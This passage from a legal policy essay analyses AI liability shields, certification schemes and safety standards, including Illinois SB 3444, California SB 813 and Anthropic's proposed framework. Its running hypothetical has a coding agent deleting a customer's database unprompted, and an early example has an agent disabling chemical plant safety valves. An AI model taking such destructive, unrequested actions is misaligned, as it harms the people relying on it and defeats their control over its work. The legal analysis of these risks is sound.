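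So the shield covers only the worst accidents. Suppose an AI agent acting alone disables the safety valves at a chemical plant, causing less than $1 billion in damage. The victims can sue the developer for negligence if 99 people are seriously injured, but the developer can invoke the shield once that number reaches 100. The bill offers the victims no other source of compensation, though one could defend the threshold on the grounds that very large claims are the most likely to bankrupt a company.

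The first document is a safety and security protocol. It must give a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds and safeguards it uses, how it secures its models, how it monitors them after release, and how it decides that a model needs further assessment. It must also state whether and how the developer will use third parties, so a developer that won't use any could apparently comply by saying so. The second document, a transparency report, identifies the model and summarises the developer's assessment results and its response to any risks it found.

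The conditions leave developers some latitude. The developer must have followed its protocol, which no official reviews, "prior to the release" of the model. It must also describe how it will monitor the model afterwards, but the shield does not depend on carrying out that monitoring. A developer needs neither document if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. It may make "appropriate" redactions and, unlike in California, need not explain them or keep the originals.

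SB 3444's shield excludes intentional and reckless conduct but still covers a lot of carelessness. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that never thought of a cheap and obvious precaution may be negligent without being reckless, and under the bill its victims would lose. The shield also isn't limited to negligence claims, so it would seem to block strict liability claims too. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objects on this ground in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Lior told Munis that the defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard.

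A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify in two other ways:

- It could commit itself to the EU's safety and security rules for AI models, which come from Article 56 of the AI Act, on codes of practice. The bill asks for the commitment, not for proof that the developer kept to it.
- It could sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its frontier models for research and evaluation, and allowing the government to release information about evaluations of public models. The developer would have to certify to the state's Attorney General that the agreement met these terms.

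Under the federal route, a public body evaluates the model, but the liability shield does not depend on the results. A developer whose model did badly could still qualify for the shield, unless releasing the model despite those results was reckless.

Another clause treats a developer as complying with the Illinois Act if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework. A company might therefore have used its compliance with California's SB 53, which expressly leaves tort remedies alone, to claim immunity in Illinois.

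### How the bill failed

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026. Its spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and make them liable for certain harms to children.

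Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". He said developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

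OpenAI changed its position within a month. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints a report on the testimony from the newsletter Transformer.

The bill never got a committee vote. The Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, which usually means a bill has stalled. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as Zimmermann reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026).

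### The case for industry standards

SB 3444 reflected badly on industry standards, but there are good reasons to let developers write them. Developers know the most about their own systems. They see a model's dangerous capabilities first, and their staff designed many of the tests for those capabilities. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. Companies had invented the practice, and the state required the less forthcoming ones to adopt it.

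Companies can also update their standards faster than legislatures can. The RAISE Act takes effect about 19 months after New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, while a developer can change its own framework as soon as it discovers a new risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules. Speed is a better argument for letting companies write the details than for letting them choose how much risk is acceptable, because the acceptable level of risk doesn't need revising every few months.

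Self-written standards also cost the public little. The state doesn't need a large staff of specialists to draft technical rules, and New York will charge its new office's costs to the large developers. The state also saves money partly because no one checks whether the frameworks are good.

Kierans and colleagues make the most interesting argument, which is that negligence law already gives voluntary standards force. They cite *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand's decision about tugboats without working radios, but they treat the lack of radios as common practice and Hand did not.

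Kierans and colleagues take their main example from NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, which suggests that organisations plan how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Leading developers had publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks, and in 2023 they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that mentioned NIST's framework. Yet many seemed to have no halt plan. Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies may already be breaching their duty of care, and would be liable for damage that resulted from not having a plan.

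The first half of this argument is sound, but its conclusion about liability goes too far. If a developer warned of catastrophe, endorsed a standard and then ignored it, a jury could well hold that against the developer. But NIST tells organisations to apply its framework "as best suits their needs", so the developer could argue that it had managed the risk another way. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation.

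Kierans and colleagues trust NIST's framework partly because NIST is a public agency that consulted widely before publishing it. Their argument supports voluntary standards, but it gives much less support to a standard that the defendant wrote alone. They also don't think voluntary standards are enough, and recommend a federal certification programme with capped liability for companies that comply.

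Research on civil nuclear power, with input from judges, lawyers and insurers, found that thorough governance records can reduce an operator's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. If AI works the same way, a developer would benefit from keeping good records even if no statute shields it from liability.

### When the defendant writes the test

A weakness of a self-written standard in a lawsuit is that the defendant wrote the test the court will use to judge its conduct. How much this matters depends on how much weight the law gives to meeting the standard.

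Suppose two companies are about to release equally dangerous models under a law like SB 3444. Precise AI has promised to run 1,000 simulated hacking tasks and hold back any model that completes more than 10. Vague AI has promised to assess cyber risk by whatever methods it considers appropriate. Precise AI's model completes 30 tasks, and the company releases it anyway. Vague AI runs a handful of tests, finds nothing alarming and releases its model, which would also have completed 30 of Precise AI's tasks.

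Both models later cause a critical harm. Precise AI loses the shield because it broke its protocol, and its test results may be evidence of recklessness. Vague AI probably keeps the shield because it followed its protocol. Precise AI deserves to lose it, but a lawyer advising a third company would notice that Vague AI fared better because it promised little and examined its model less closely.

SB 53 creates a milder version of the same incentive, since it penalises companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones. But Vague AI would gain much less from its wording under California law, because a jury could decide that a careful developer would have run the 1,000 tasks, whatever Vague AI had written in its framework. A standard written by the defendant is tolerable in ordinary negligence law because the jury can reject it, and SB 3444 would have removed that power for the largest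 harms.

Some pressures discourage companies from writing weak standards. Customers, journalists and rivals can read a published framework, and one that is much weaker than its competitors' may embarrass the company. The Illinois bill also listed topics that a protocol had to cover. A deliberately empty protocol might help prove recklessness, especially if the company's own researchers had warned that its tests were inadequate.

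These pressures seem weakest when a company would rather not know about a problem. Kierans and colleagues cite a study that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, with serious safety issues persisting despite formal compliance. An outside auditor might not help, because Vague AI would pass an audit that only checked whether a developer did what it wrote down.

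## How would a public–private scheme set and check standards?

Under a public–private scheme, developers no longer write their own safety tests. The main designs differ in who writes them instead. Some use private certifiers that compete for developers' business under a government licence. Others use a public commission, or an agency that can keep a dangerous model off the market, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane.

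### Regulatory markets

Most of these designs borrow from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Gillian Hadfield, of the University of Toronto, was advising OpenAI at the time, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that the industry bodies that have this knowledge don't answer to voters. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards, and the public has to buy the finished standards to read them. Hadfield and Clark see little harm in engineers settling the rules for steam boilers, as the Franklin Institute did in 1836, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But ISO's 2021 document on bias in AI systems deals with discrimination, and people disagree about what counts as fair treatment.

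Under the proposed scheme, the government would decide what results it wants, and private regulators would compete to find ways of achieving them. Every developer in the field would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later.

Suppose the government caps the accident rate for self-driving cars. A company that wants to regulate carmakers applies for a licence by showing that its methods would keep its clients' cars under the cap. It might collect driving data, use machine learning to pick out dangerous behaviour, and require the carmaker to correct it. Each carmaker signs a contract with a licensed regulator. That contract, together with the government's authorisation, lets the regulator impose requirements and collect fines. The government tracks accidents involving each regulator's clients. If there are too many, it can attach conditions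 to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The same arrangement could work for banks. The government might set a minimum level of consumer access to credit. A regulator might require the banks it oversees to use differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to data so that analysts can't pick out individual customers. Officials would check the regulator by auditing random samples of those banks' transactions for money laundering. For drones with facial recognition, the government might limit how easily malicious users can get into the software, and government testers would try to break in.

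Regulators in this market compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, because each must deliver the required results to keep its licence. This only works if the government can measure those results. If it can't, a developer looking for a lenient regulator will probably find one without the government knowing.

Common harms are easy to measure. Suppose two certifiers each have clients that run a total of 50 million coding sessions a month. If one group's agents make one unrequested deletion per million sessions and the other's make two, officials would see about 50 deletions against 100 and could tell within a month which certifier was doing worse. The risk of catastrophe is much harder to measure. If one certifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and the other's have a 2% chance, the safer group has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the riskier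 group has an 82% chance. The government would therefore learn very little from a decade without a disaster.

For the worst risks, then, officials would have to judge certifiers by something they can observe sooner, such as how certified models perform in tests. Choosing those tests requires the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark say governments lack. Their design would make the shortage of public expertise less damaging but wouldn't end it.

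Hadfield and Clark also want the market to be international. They imagine seven regulators that check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three examine the training data, three run statistical tests on the working system, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Country A licenses all seven. Country B doesn't trust the panels, and Country C doesn't trust checks on training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, while a company that hires the regulator with the panels needs a second regulator to sell in Country B. Each country keeps its own rules, and companies don't need a different regulator in each country.

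A market of private regulators may be a poor fit for frontier AI because so few developers would be customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a type of AI, since each regulator needs several clients and has to fear losing them. They suggest antitrust enforcement, limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, but none of these would increase the number of customers.

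### Ball's voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the idea to the companies that build the most advanced models. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that explores private governance of AI. Participation in the proposed scheme is voluntary. Developers that join choose a private certifier, which publishes safety and security standards and audits its clients against them once a year. In return, the developers get protection from some lawsuits.

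A government commission licenses the certifiers. A federal version would include officials such as the director of NIST and members that Congress and the president appoint, ideally from outside government. The commission could approve certifiers, investigate them and take away their licences, but it would have no broad power to make rules. It would judge applicants only on whether they had the technical ability to do the job.

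In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the required results before anyone gets a licence. In Ball's proposal, a commission picks certifiers it considers competent and lets them decide what counts as safe. Legislators could add targets later, such as a limit on incidents causing injury or property damage, once there was enough data to set them.

Ball keeps the commission weak because a single powerful regulator would attract lobbying from AI companies and from the professions that AI threatens. Lawyers or doctors might press it to require that a licensed human review AI's work. Ball also expects private certifiers to adopt new technology faster than an agency would, and to face pressure from rivals if they burden their clients with pointless rules.

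A certifier may also lose clients by imposing rules that are useful but burdensome. Ball's main safeguard against this race to the bottom is a collective penalty. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer with that certifier's approval loses legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

A shorter version in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, illustrates the penalty with two invented companies, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, that share a certifier. Ganthropic releases a model without an expensive fix for a well-known attack, and an attacker steals data from hundreds of millions of users. Investigators discover that the certifier quietly agreed to let Ganthropic cut corners. The certifier loses its licence, and both companies lose their protection. BlopenAI can find a new certifier, but Ganthropic may struggle to.

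The threat of revocation gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. It works less well against a secret deal, which BlopenAI had no obvious way of discovering. It may also be hard to carry out. If there were only two certifiers, revoking one licence could strip protection from half the industry, and a commission might tolerate sloppy work instead. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and reserves it for serious misconduct. A certifier can drop one bad client without affecting the others, but the commission has no comparable way to deal with a mediocre certifier.

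It is also unclear how the commission would recognise a negligent certifier. Ball mentions the easy case, in which a certifier ignores a client's violations. It would be harder to tell whether a certifier had adopted a weak standard, because the commission would have no standard of its own to compare it with. Juries have much the same difficulty in judging AI developers today.

Ball would protect certifiers' independence, possibly by requiring their staff to sell shares in AI companies, barring people who had recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, or capping the share of jobs such people could fill. The certificate would cover the whole company because developers update their models almost weekly. A yearly audit could miss dozens of those updates, so certifiers may need the automated monitoring that Ball hopes they will build.

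### A standing public commission

A public commission could instead publish the standards itself and leave only the testing to private auditors. A summer 2026 version of California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, shows in some detail how this might work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes that version and the amendments agreed in July. The law California enacted in September dropped the commission (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

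The commission would have had seven members: one from a large AI business, one from a small AI business, an accountant, an academic, a civil society representative, a worker representative, and the Attorney General or a delegate. They would have reviewed existing standards from government agencies, standards bodies, auditors and developers, and considered drafts from independent experts. They would then have published their own standards online, stating which kind of AI each one covered and when they last revised it.

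The bill provided for two tiers of standards. A minimum standard would test whether a system met California's legal requirements. An advanced standard would test whether it went substantially beyond those requirements, followed the best current practice and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". If no state law required a coding agent to ask before deleting files, only an advanced standard could have addressed a loss like PocketOS's.

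Auditors would have applied the standards. The commission would have set the criteria for identifying the most capable auditors, and the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency would have designated those auditors to assess the advanced tier. An auditor risked suspension for ignoring the standards, misrepresenting its findings, having conflicts of interest or keeping poor records. These grounds all concern the auditor's own conduct, so an honest auditor whose clients kept having accidents could apparently have continued working. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, it would have lost its licence.

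The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The objection is strong if the commissioners write the standards themselves, but weaker if they only choose among experts' drafts. The committee's analyst suggested more staff, or working groups that would draft each standard and make recommendations to the commission.

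The advocacy group Encode worried about politics instead, because the governor would have appointed nearly all the members. The bill's author agreed to let the Assembly's Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee choose one member each, which still left the governor appointing four of the seven members.

### The aviation model

In the United States, an airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that government should regulate the most powerful AI models in a similar way. He compares these models to cars, planes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly.

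Anthropic previously favoured laws that made developers disclose their safety practices, partly because nobody knew exactly which risks to regulate. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. His main example is the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, a power the plan borrows from aviation. A government agency could do the testing, or it could authorise and inspect private organisations to do it. Amodei calls the second option a "regulatory markets" approach, so the plan's testing might look a lot like Hadfield and Clark's.

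Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Each developer would write its own safety framework and risk reports. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the models and publish an opinion.

The government agency could act if the developer failed to publish the required documents or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time and access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

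The FAA publishes detailed technical rules and approves a design before passengers fly in it. Anthropic's framework has no comparable rules about how a model must perform, and it doesn't require developers to get a licence before each release. One of its optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, so a properly documented model would stay on the market unless the developer or a private evaluator called it dangerous. Another would require the agency to go to court for any remedy.

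Full public standard-setting would go further. The agency itself would decide, for example, what score on a test of biological weapons knowledge would require a developer to add safeguards, and private laboratories would run the test. That requires a test that reliably separates dangerous models from safe ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline.

Even the milder version is stricter than the federal framework that OpenAI published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator cannot block a deployment under OpenAI's framework.

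Anthropic's best idea is for the government to rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random. This is meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator. The government or a common industry fund could pay for the evaluations. Developers would then have few ways to reward leniency, because they would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly.

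David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. The comparison would fit a true FAA for AI better than Anthropic's framework, since a DMV requires a licence before people drive.

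### How the designs differ

| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal | SB 813's commission (July 2026) | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if they are large enough |
| What does the standard cover? | Results the government chooses | Whatever the certifier chooses | Internal controls and performance, plus proven results in the advanced tier | Four kinds of catastrophic risk |
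| Who pays the certifier? | The developer | Private funders; audit fees left open | Left open | Possibly the government or a common industry fund |
| How often do the rules change? | Whenever a certifier improves its methods | Whenever a certifier chooses | "Regularly" | Yearly review of which developers are covered |
| What can cost a certifier its status? | Failing the government's tests of results | Negligence, such as ignoring violations | Bad audits, false reports, conflicts of interest or poor records | Lack of independence or skill, if the government adopts licensing |
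| Can the public body rewrite the standard? | It sets the results but leaves methods to the certifier | No | Yes | It can set rules for evaluators, but perhaps not overrule their findings |

A voluntary scheme has to reward developers for joining, and a certifier can't set requirements that cost a company more than the reward is worth. If certification would cost a developer $20 million a year and save it $15 million in expected legal costs, the developer will probably stay out, however dangerous its models are. A mandatory scheme would cover that developer, but it would leave no uncertified companies to compare with the certified ones. Ball wants that comparison to test whether certification works better than ordinary lawsuits.

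Hadfield and Clark propose that developers pay for oversight, partly so that it doesn't depend on taxes and government budgets. But a certifier's income then comes from the companies it is supposed to discipline. A common fund avoids this, though someone still has to decide how much each evaluator gets. An early version of SB 813 would also have let the state charge certifiers fees to cover its own costs.

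Private certifiers can revise their standards fastest. SB 813 originally required the commission to review its standards at least once a year, but the July amendments changed this to "regularly" so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing a growing number of standards. If a standard changes every month, however, lawyers will argue in court about which version applied on the day of the accident, so it would help if certifiers dated every revision and kept the old versions.

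Whether the public body can amend a standard affects how strict the standard will be. Suppose a certifier's draft allows a coding agent one unrequested deletion in 20,000 trial tasks. The commission would prefer one in 100,000, but it can only accept or reject the draft. It will probably accept, because rejection would leave no limit in place. A certifier that expects this has little reason to propose a stricter limit, unless a rival has a stricter draft ready.

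A commission that can rewrite the draft avoids this problem, but it needs enough expertise to do it well, and it may meddle. Hadfield and Clark worry that after a well-publicised accident, politicians will start dictating details they had left to private regulators, and that developers will then stop taking those regulators seriously. A reasonable compromise is to let the commission send a draft back with reasons and withhold approval until the certifier has dealt with them, which keeps the certifier responsible for the wording.

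### Objections to delegating public power

All four designs let people outside the legislature decide, at least in part, how much danger the public should accept. Legislatures often give them little guidance. SB 813 required the commission to consider whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people it affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. Two sensible commissions could draw very different standards from those words.

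Hadfield and Clark say the government should set the required results through its normal public processes. But their examples include principles as vague as "maintaining public confidence in road safety", which a regulator could satisfy through advertising. Ball wants legislatures to settle conflicts between economic interests and would confine the commission to physical harm and loss of property. This narrows the commission's scope but doesn't specify how much harm is too much. Delegation is easiest to defend when the legislature has set a numerical limit on harm, or at least said which of two harms matters more.

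The Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 813 did not say whether the commission's standards were advice or something closer to regulation. The bill also did not say whether the commission had to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment before an agency adopts a regulation. The committee's analyst suggested using that process, but the July amendments didn't require it. The omission would matter more if courts gave the standards much weight.

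American constitutional law also limits how much power a legislature can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. A voluntary scheme is less open to this objection because no developer has to accept the certifier's rules. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would be more open to it, since developers must hire a private regulator that can fine them. Close government supervision would help defend their scheme.

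Another objection is that governments may be too weak to supervise anybody. Hadfield and Clark themselves note that credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and were largely free from liability for their errors. They also note that government inspectors repeatedly reported that the FAA's oversight was inadequate before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The second example weakens the case for using the FAA as a model, because the agency failed to adequately supervise work it had delegated.

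They reply that delegation gives the government less to do. Instead of watching 1,000 AI companies, it might watch five or ten private regulators, which would also have an interest in exposing each other's cheating. This is persuasive for a field with 1,000 companies, but only a handful build frontier models, so the government might end up supervising three certifiers instead of five developers. The case for using private certifiers at the frontier therefore has to rest on the certifiers' skills and technology.

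Ball's argument about funding has a similar weakness. Congress has failed to fund the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, despite support from both parties, and Ball concludes that Congress can't be trusted to fund an AI regulator. But the same Congress would have to fund Ball's licensing commission. Ball could fairly reply that a small commission costs less than a full regulator, and that private donors would pay for the certifiers. Ball also concedes that a federal agency would probably license certifiers better than a state could, and proposes state action only because Congress seems unlikely to act.

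The certifiers may not be ready either. In a letter about a related California bill, several technology trade associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Anthropic agrees that a mature industry does not yet exist and would give developers six months after a law passes to hire an evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's plan for describing the preemption of state law in much more detail than the measurement methods and assessors the plan depends on. Under a licensing scheme, the government could refuse to license any certifier until a competent one applied, though a legislature that had promised developers legal protection might find it hard to wait.

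When standard-setting is delegated, rules that keep industry staff away from certifiers can also exclude many of the people who understand the models. Ball proposes capping the number of industry staff instead of banning them. SB 813 gave two of the seven seats to AI businesses.

The public has a harder time taking part, because small charities, unlike large companies, can't pay employees to sit on standards committees for years. SB 813 partly addressed this by reserving seats for workers and civil society and providing for every standard to be made public. Ball's certifiers would also publish their standards, but the proposal gives outsiders no right to comment on drafts. Someone in PocketOS's position might not read the standard until the developer produced it in court after the accident.

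## What legal protection could compliance buy?

A legislature can give a safety certificate almost any legal effect, from none to complete immunity from suit. People who favour certification don't always specify which effect they want. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, said at an event MeriTalk covered that a certificate "would count on the back end" of a negligence claim as showing that the developer had met a standard of care. "Count" could mean that the jury hears about the certificate as evidence, or that the certificate defeats the claim.

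The options can be compared by adding some invented facts to the imagined PocketOS suit. The deleted records cannot be recovered, the loss is $300,000, and the court treats lost data as damaged property. A licensed certifier approved the developer in January. In February the developer's staff learned from users' reports that its agent sometimes deleted databases unprompted. They knew a confirmation step would prevent this but put off adding one. In April the agent deleted PocketOS's database.

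| Effect of the certificate | Who must prove what | What PocketOS can recover | Does it matter that the developer ignored the February reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statutory effect | PocketOS proves negligence, and the judge decides whether the jury hears about the certificate | $300,000, plus punitive damages if the conduct was bad enough | Yes, they are PocketOS's best evidence |
| Evidence of care | PocketOS proves negligence, and the jury hears about the certificate | The same | Yes |
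| Rebuttable presumption of care | PocketOS has to overcome the presumption | The same | Yes, they help to overcome it |
| Affirmative defence | The developer proves that it met the statute's conditions | Nothing, if the defence succeeds | Only if the conditions cover known dangers |
| Bar on punitive damages | PocketOS proves negligence, and the developer proves that it qualifies for the bar | $300,000 | Yes, and they may lift the bar |
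| Immunity for user misuse | The developer shows that a user's misuse caused the harm | $300,000 and perhaps punitive damages, since nobody misused the agent | Yes |
| Full immunity | The developer shows that it qualifies | Nothing | Only if the statute has an exception |
| Preemption | The developer shows that federal law displaces the claim | Nothing, unless Congress provides another remedy | Only if federal law leaves room for such a claim |

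The rows are ordered roughly from the weakest protection to the strongest, although a bar on punitive damages costs PocketOS much less than an affirmative defence does.

The first two rows are close to current law. They differ mainly in places like Pennsylvania, where a judge in a strict liability case may keep the certificate from the jury. A statute can guarantee that jurors hear about it, and the enacted version of SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit. Under either rule, the certificate would barely help this developer, because it describes the company in January and PocketOS's complaint is about what the company did after February.

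### Two kinds of presumption

California's Evidence Code contains two kinds of rebuttable presumption. Under the kind governed by section 604 (reproduced in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 604*), the jury must assume the presumed fact until the other side introduces evidence that would support the opposite finding. The jury then decides "without regard to the presumption". Lawyers call this a "bursting bubble" presumption. Jurors may still draw their own conclusions from the certificate, but the presumption gives it no extra weight, because under section 600 a presumption "is not evidence".

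Section 606, in Counsel Stack's *California § 606* (2026), puts the burden of proof on the party the presumption operates against. That party has to persuade the jury that the presumed fact is false, and loses if the jury finds the two sides equally convincing.

Neither version would change much in an ordinary negligence claim. PocketOS already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury that carelessness is more likely than not. The February reports would end a section 604 presumption as soon as PocketOS introduced them. Section 606 would give PocketOS the burden of persuading the jury, which it already has, though jurors might be impressed to hear a judge say that the law presumes the developer was careful.

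The choice can decide a case when the developer would otherwise have the burden of proof. California has a rule like this for design defects. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused the injury can leave the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose a statute presumed that a certified agent's design was not defective, and the two sides' experts were equally convincing:

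- With no presumption, the developer loses, because it had to prove its case and failed.
- With a section 604 presumption, the developer still loses. PocketOS's expert burst the bubble, and the burden of proof never moved.
- With a section 606 presumption, PocketOS loses.

A legislature can also raise the standard of proof. Section 662 in Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009) presumes that whoever holds the legal title to property is its full beneficial owner, and only "clear and convincing proof" rebuts this. If an AI statute used the same phrase, PocketOS would have to show it was highly probable that the developer was careless. That would help a certified developer in a negligence case far more than section 606 does on its own.

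If a statute doesn't specify which kind of presumption it creates, a California court looks at the presumption's purpose. A presumption that only makes trials easier to run is the weaker kind. One that serves a wider policy, such as the stability of property titles, is the stronger kind, which shifts the burden of proof. Encouraging developers to get certified looks like a wider policy, so a court might well choose the stronger kind. But *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) includes amendments under which contrary "admissible evidence" could have overcome SB 813's presumption, which sounds like the weaker kind. A drafter could avoid this dispute by citing the section number for the intended kind.

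### Defences that defeat the claim

With an affirmative defence, the developer can win even if the jury thinks it was careless. But the developer has to prove that it met the statute's conditions, so the value of the defence depends on those conditions.

Under the first version of SB 813, a defendant needed to show only that a licensed certifier's approval of the model or application was in force when the injury happened. The defence failed only against claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described this as "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer.

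PocketOS would lose under that rule too. The developer's staff knew about the deletions in February, but they didn't intend to delete anyone's database, and carelessness about a known danger is not intent. The certificate would therefore have protected the developer from liability even for a danger its staff learned about after certification.

Ohio's cybersecurity law, in force since 2018, has much stricter conditions. The law (Ohio Legislative Service Commission, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*) gives a business an affirmative defence to tort claims that its poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The statute lists the frameworks, which include several NIST publications and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. A business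 that handles payment cards can use the card industry's standard only together with another framework on the list. When a framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the revised version.

Ohio doesn't require a certificate, but a company that wants the defence must prove in court that its programme conformed, as Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses* explains for laws of this type. What counts as an appropriate programme depends on the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. A small clinic therefore doesn't need the same programme as a national bank, but these factors also give the parties much to dispute.

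The Ohio defence wouldn't apply to PocketOS's loss, because the statute defines a data breach as unauthorised access to and acquisition of personal data, with a risk of identity theft or fraud. The agent deleted the data and nobody stole it. But a legislature could copy the Ohio model for AI, and the February reports would then be important. An Ohio programme must be designed to protect against "anticipated threats or hazards". PocketOS would argue that a company that knows about a danger and postpones the fix has stopped maintaining such a programme. The developer would answer that its programme was sound and its staff made one bad decision.

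Utah's 2021 law addresses this problem by denying the defence to a company that had actual notice of a threat and failed to act within a reasonable time, if that threat caused the breach (Workplace Privacy Report, *Utah Is the 2nd State to Create a Safe Harbor for Companies*, 2021). An AI version of this clause would probably defeat the developer's defence if two months was long enough to add a confirmation step. Utah's law is also broader than Ohio's because it isn't expressly limited to tort claims. According to Locke Lord's *Safe Harbor Ports* (2021), nobody had yet tested how far this extended.

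Oklahoma followed with a version for hospitals only, after several hospitals and their vendors had suffered cyberattacks (Locke Lord's *More Safe Harbor Protections* (2023)).

It is hard to tell how much these laws have accomplished. Ohio's legislative staff predicted in 2018 that the Act would discourage some plaintiffs from suing and help courts dispose of cases faster, according to Quinn Emanuel, but the defence seems to have produced very little case law since. It may work so well that victims don't sue, or companies may find it too hard to prove and settle instead, and reported decisions can't show which explanation is right.

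Ohio's approach still looks better suited to AI than a certificate alone, because it depends on how the company was behaving at the time of the accident. The one-year grace period would need to be shorter for products that change almost weekly. Developers would also get less certainty than they might expect, because whether a programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework is nearly as open a question as whether the company took reasonable care, and answering it may take a full trial.

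### Limits on punitive damages

Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity law offers a milder incentive. A business with a conforming programme still has to compensate people for a data breach, but courts may not award punitive damages against it unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. New Jersey has a similar rule for FDA-approved drugs and medical devices, unless the manufacturer knowingly withheld or misrepresented information the agency required.

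Other statutes cap punitive damages instead. New Jersey's general limit is $350,000 or five times the compensatory award, whichever is greater. PocketOS, with a $300,000 loss, could collect at most $1.5 million in punitive damages there, on top of compensation.

A bar on punitive damages would still let PocketOS recover its full $300,000, so of the protections with real value to a developer, it costs victims the least. Granting it would also change fairly little, since compliance already makes punitive damages harder to win. The Connecticut exception makes sense for AI. A developer that read the February reports and chose not to make a 5-cent fix might have been grossly negligent, and a certificate issued in January is a poor reason to shield it from punitive damages.

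### The Texas NIST provision

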